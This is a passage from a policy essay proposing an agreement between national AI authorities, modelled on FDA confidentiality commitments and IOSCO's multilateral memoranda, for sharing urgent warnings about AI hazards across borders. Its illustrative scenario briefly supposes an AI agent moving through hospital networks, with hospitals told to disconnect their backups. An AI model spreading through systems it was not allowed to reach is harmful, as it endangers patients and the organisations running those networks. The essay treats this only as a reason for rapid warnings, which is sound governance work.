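| Assessment of the partner's law | Certification that the partner can protect trade secrets | A check that its public-records law wouldn't force it to reveal an unpatched flaw |
| Written undertaking | Signed before any trade secret moves | Signed before any incident, with a contact on each side who answers at any hour |
| Limits on use | Civil and administrative regulation | Protecting systems and looking for intruders |
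| Consent to disclosure | The company's permission, with a few exceptions | Advance permission to pass the protective steps to organisations at risk |
| Notice of demands for access | Demands by courts and legislatures | The same, plus notice if another part of the government asks for the warning |

The medicines commitment keeps trade secrets among regulators, which works because regulators decide whether a factory is safe. But a warning that stays inside Belmar's health ministry protects no patients, because hospitals have to receive the instruction to disconnect their backups. Most importantly, Arden should give permission to share that instruction with hospitals when it signs the agreement, before the agent is moving through their networks.

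Arden would benefit less from a hostile government's promises about how it will use information than from an agreed format and a contact who knows what the message means. The arrangement should also let Arden withhold the name of an unpatched program, since a government would probably never sign one that required it to reveal every flaw to a rival.

Signing such an arrangement wouldn't give Arden's officials a power they lack under their own law. The FDA could sign because Congress had authorised it, and IOSCO made applicants prove that they had the authority. AI authorities could adapt IOSCO's questionnaire to ask each other whether an official may lawfully tell a foreign government, without being asked and within a day, that an AI system has created a hazard. A country that answered no could still join the list of those committed to changing their law.

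A modest agreement would also attract more countries than an ambitious one. IOSCO has a second memorandum that requires regulators to have stronger investigative powers. When Malaysia, Kenya and Spain signed it in May 2025, only 27 others had done so, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU*.
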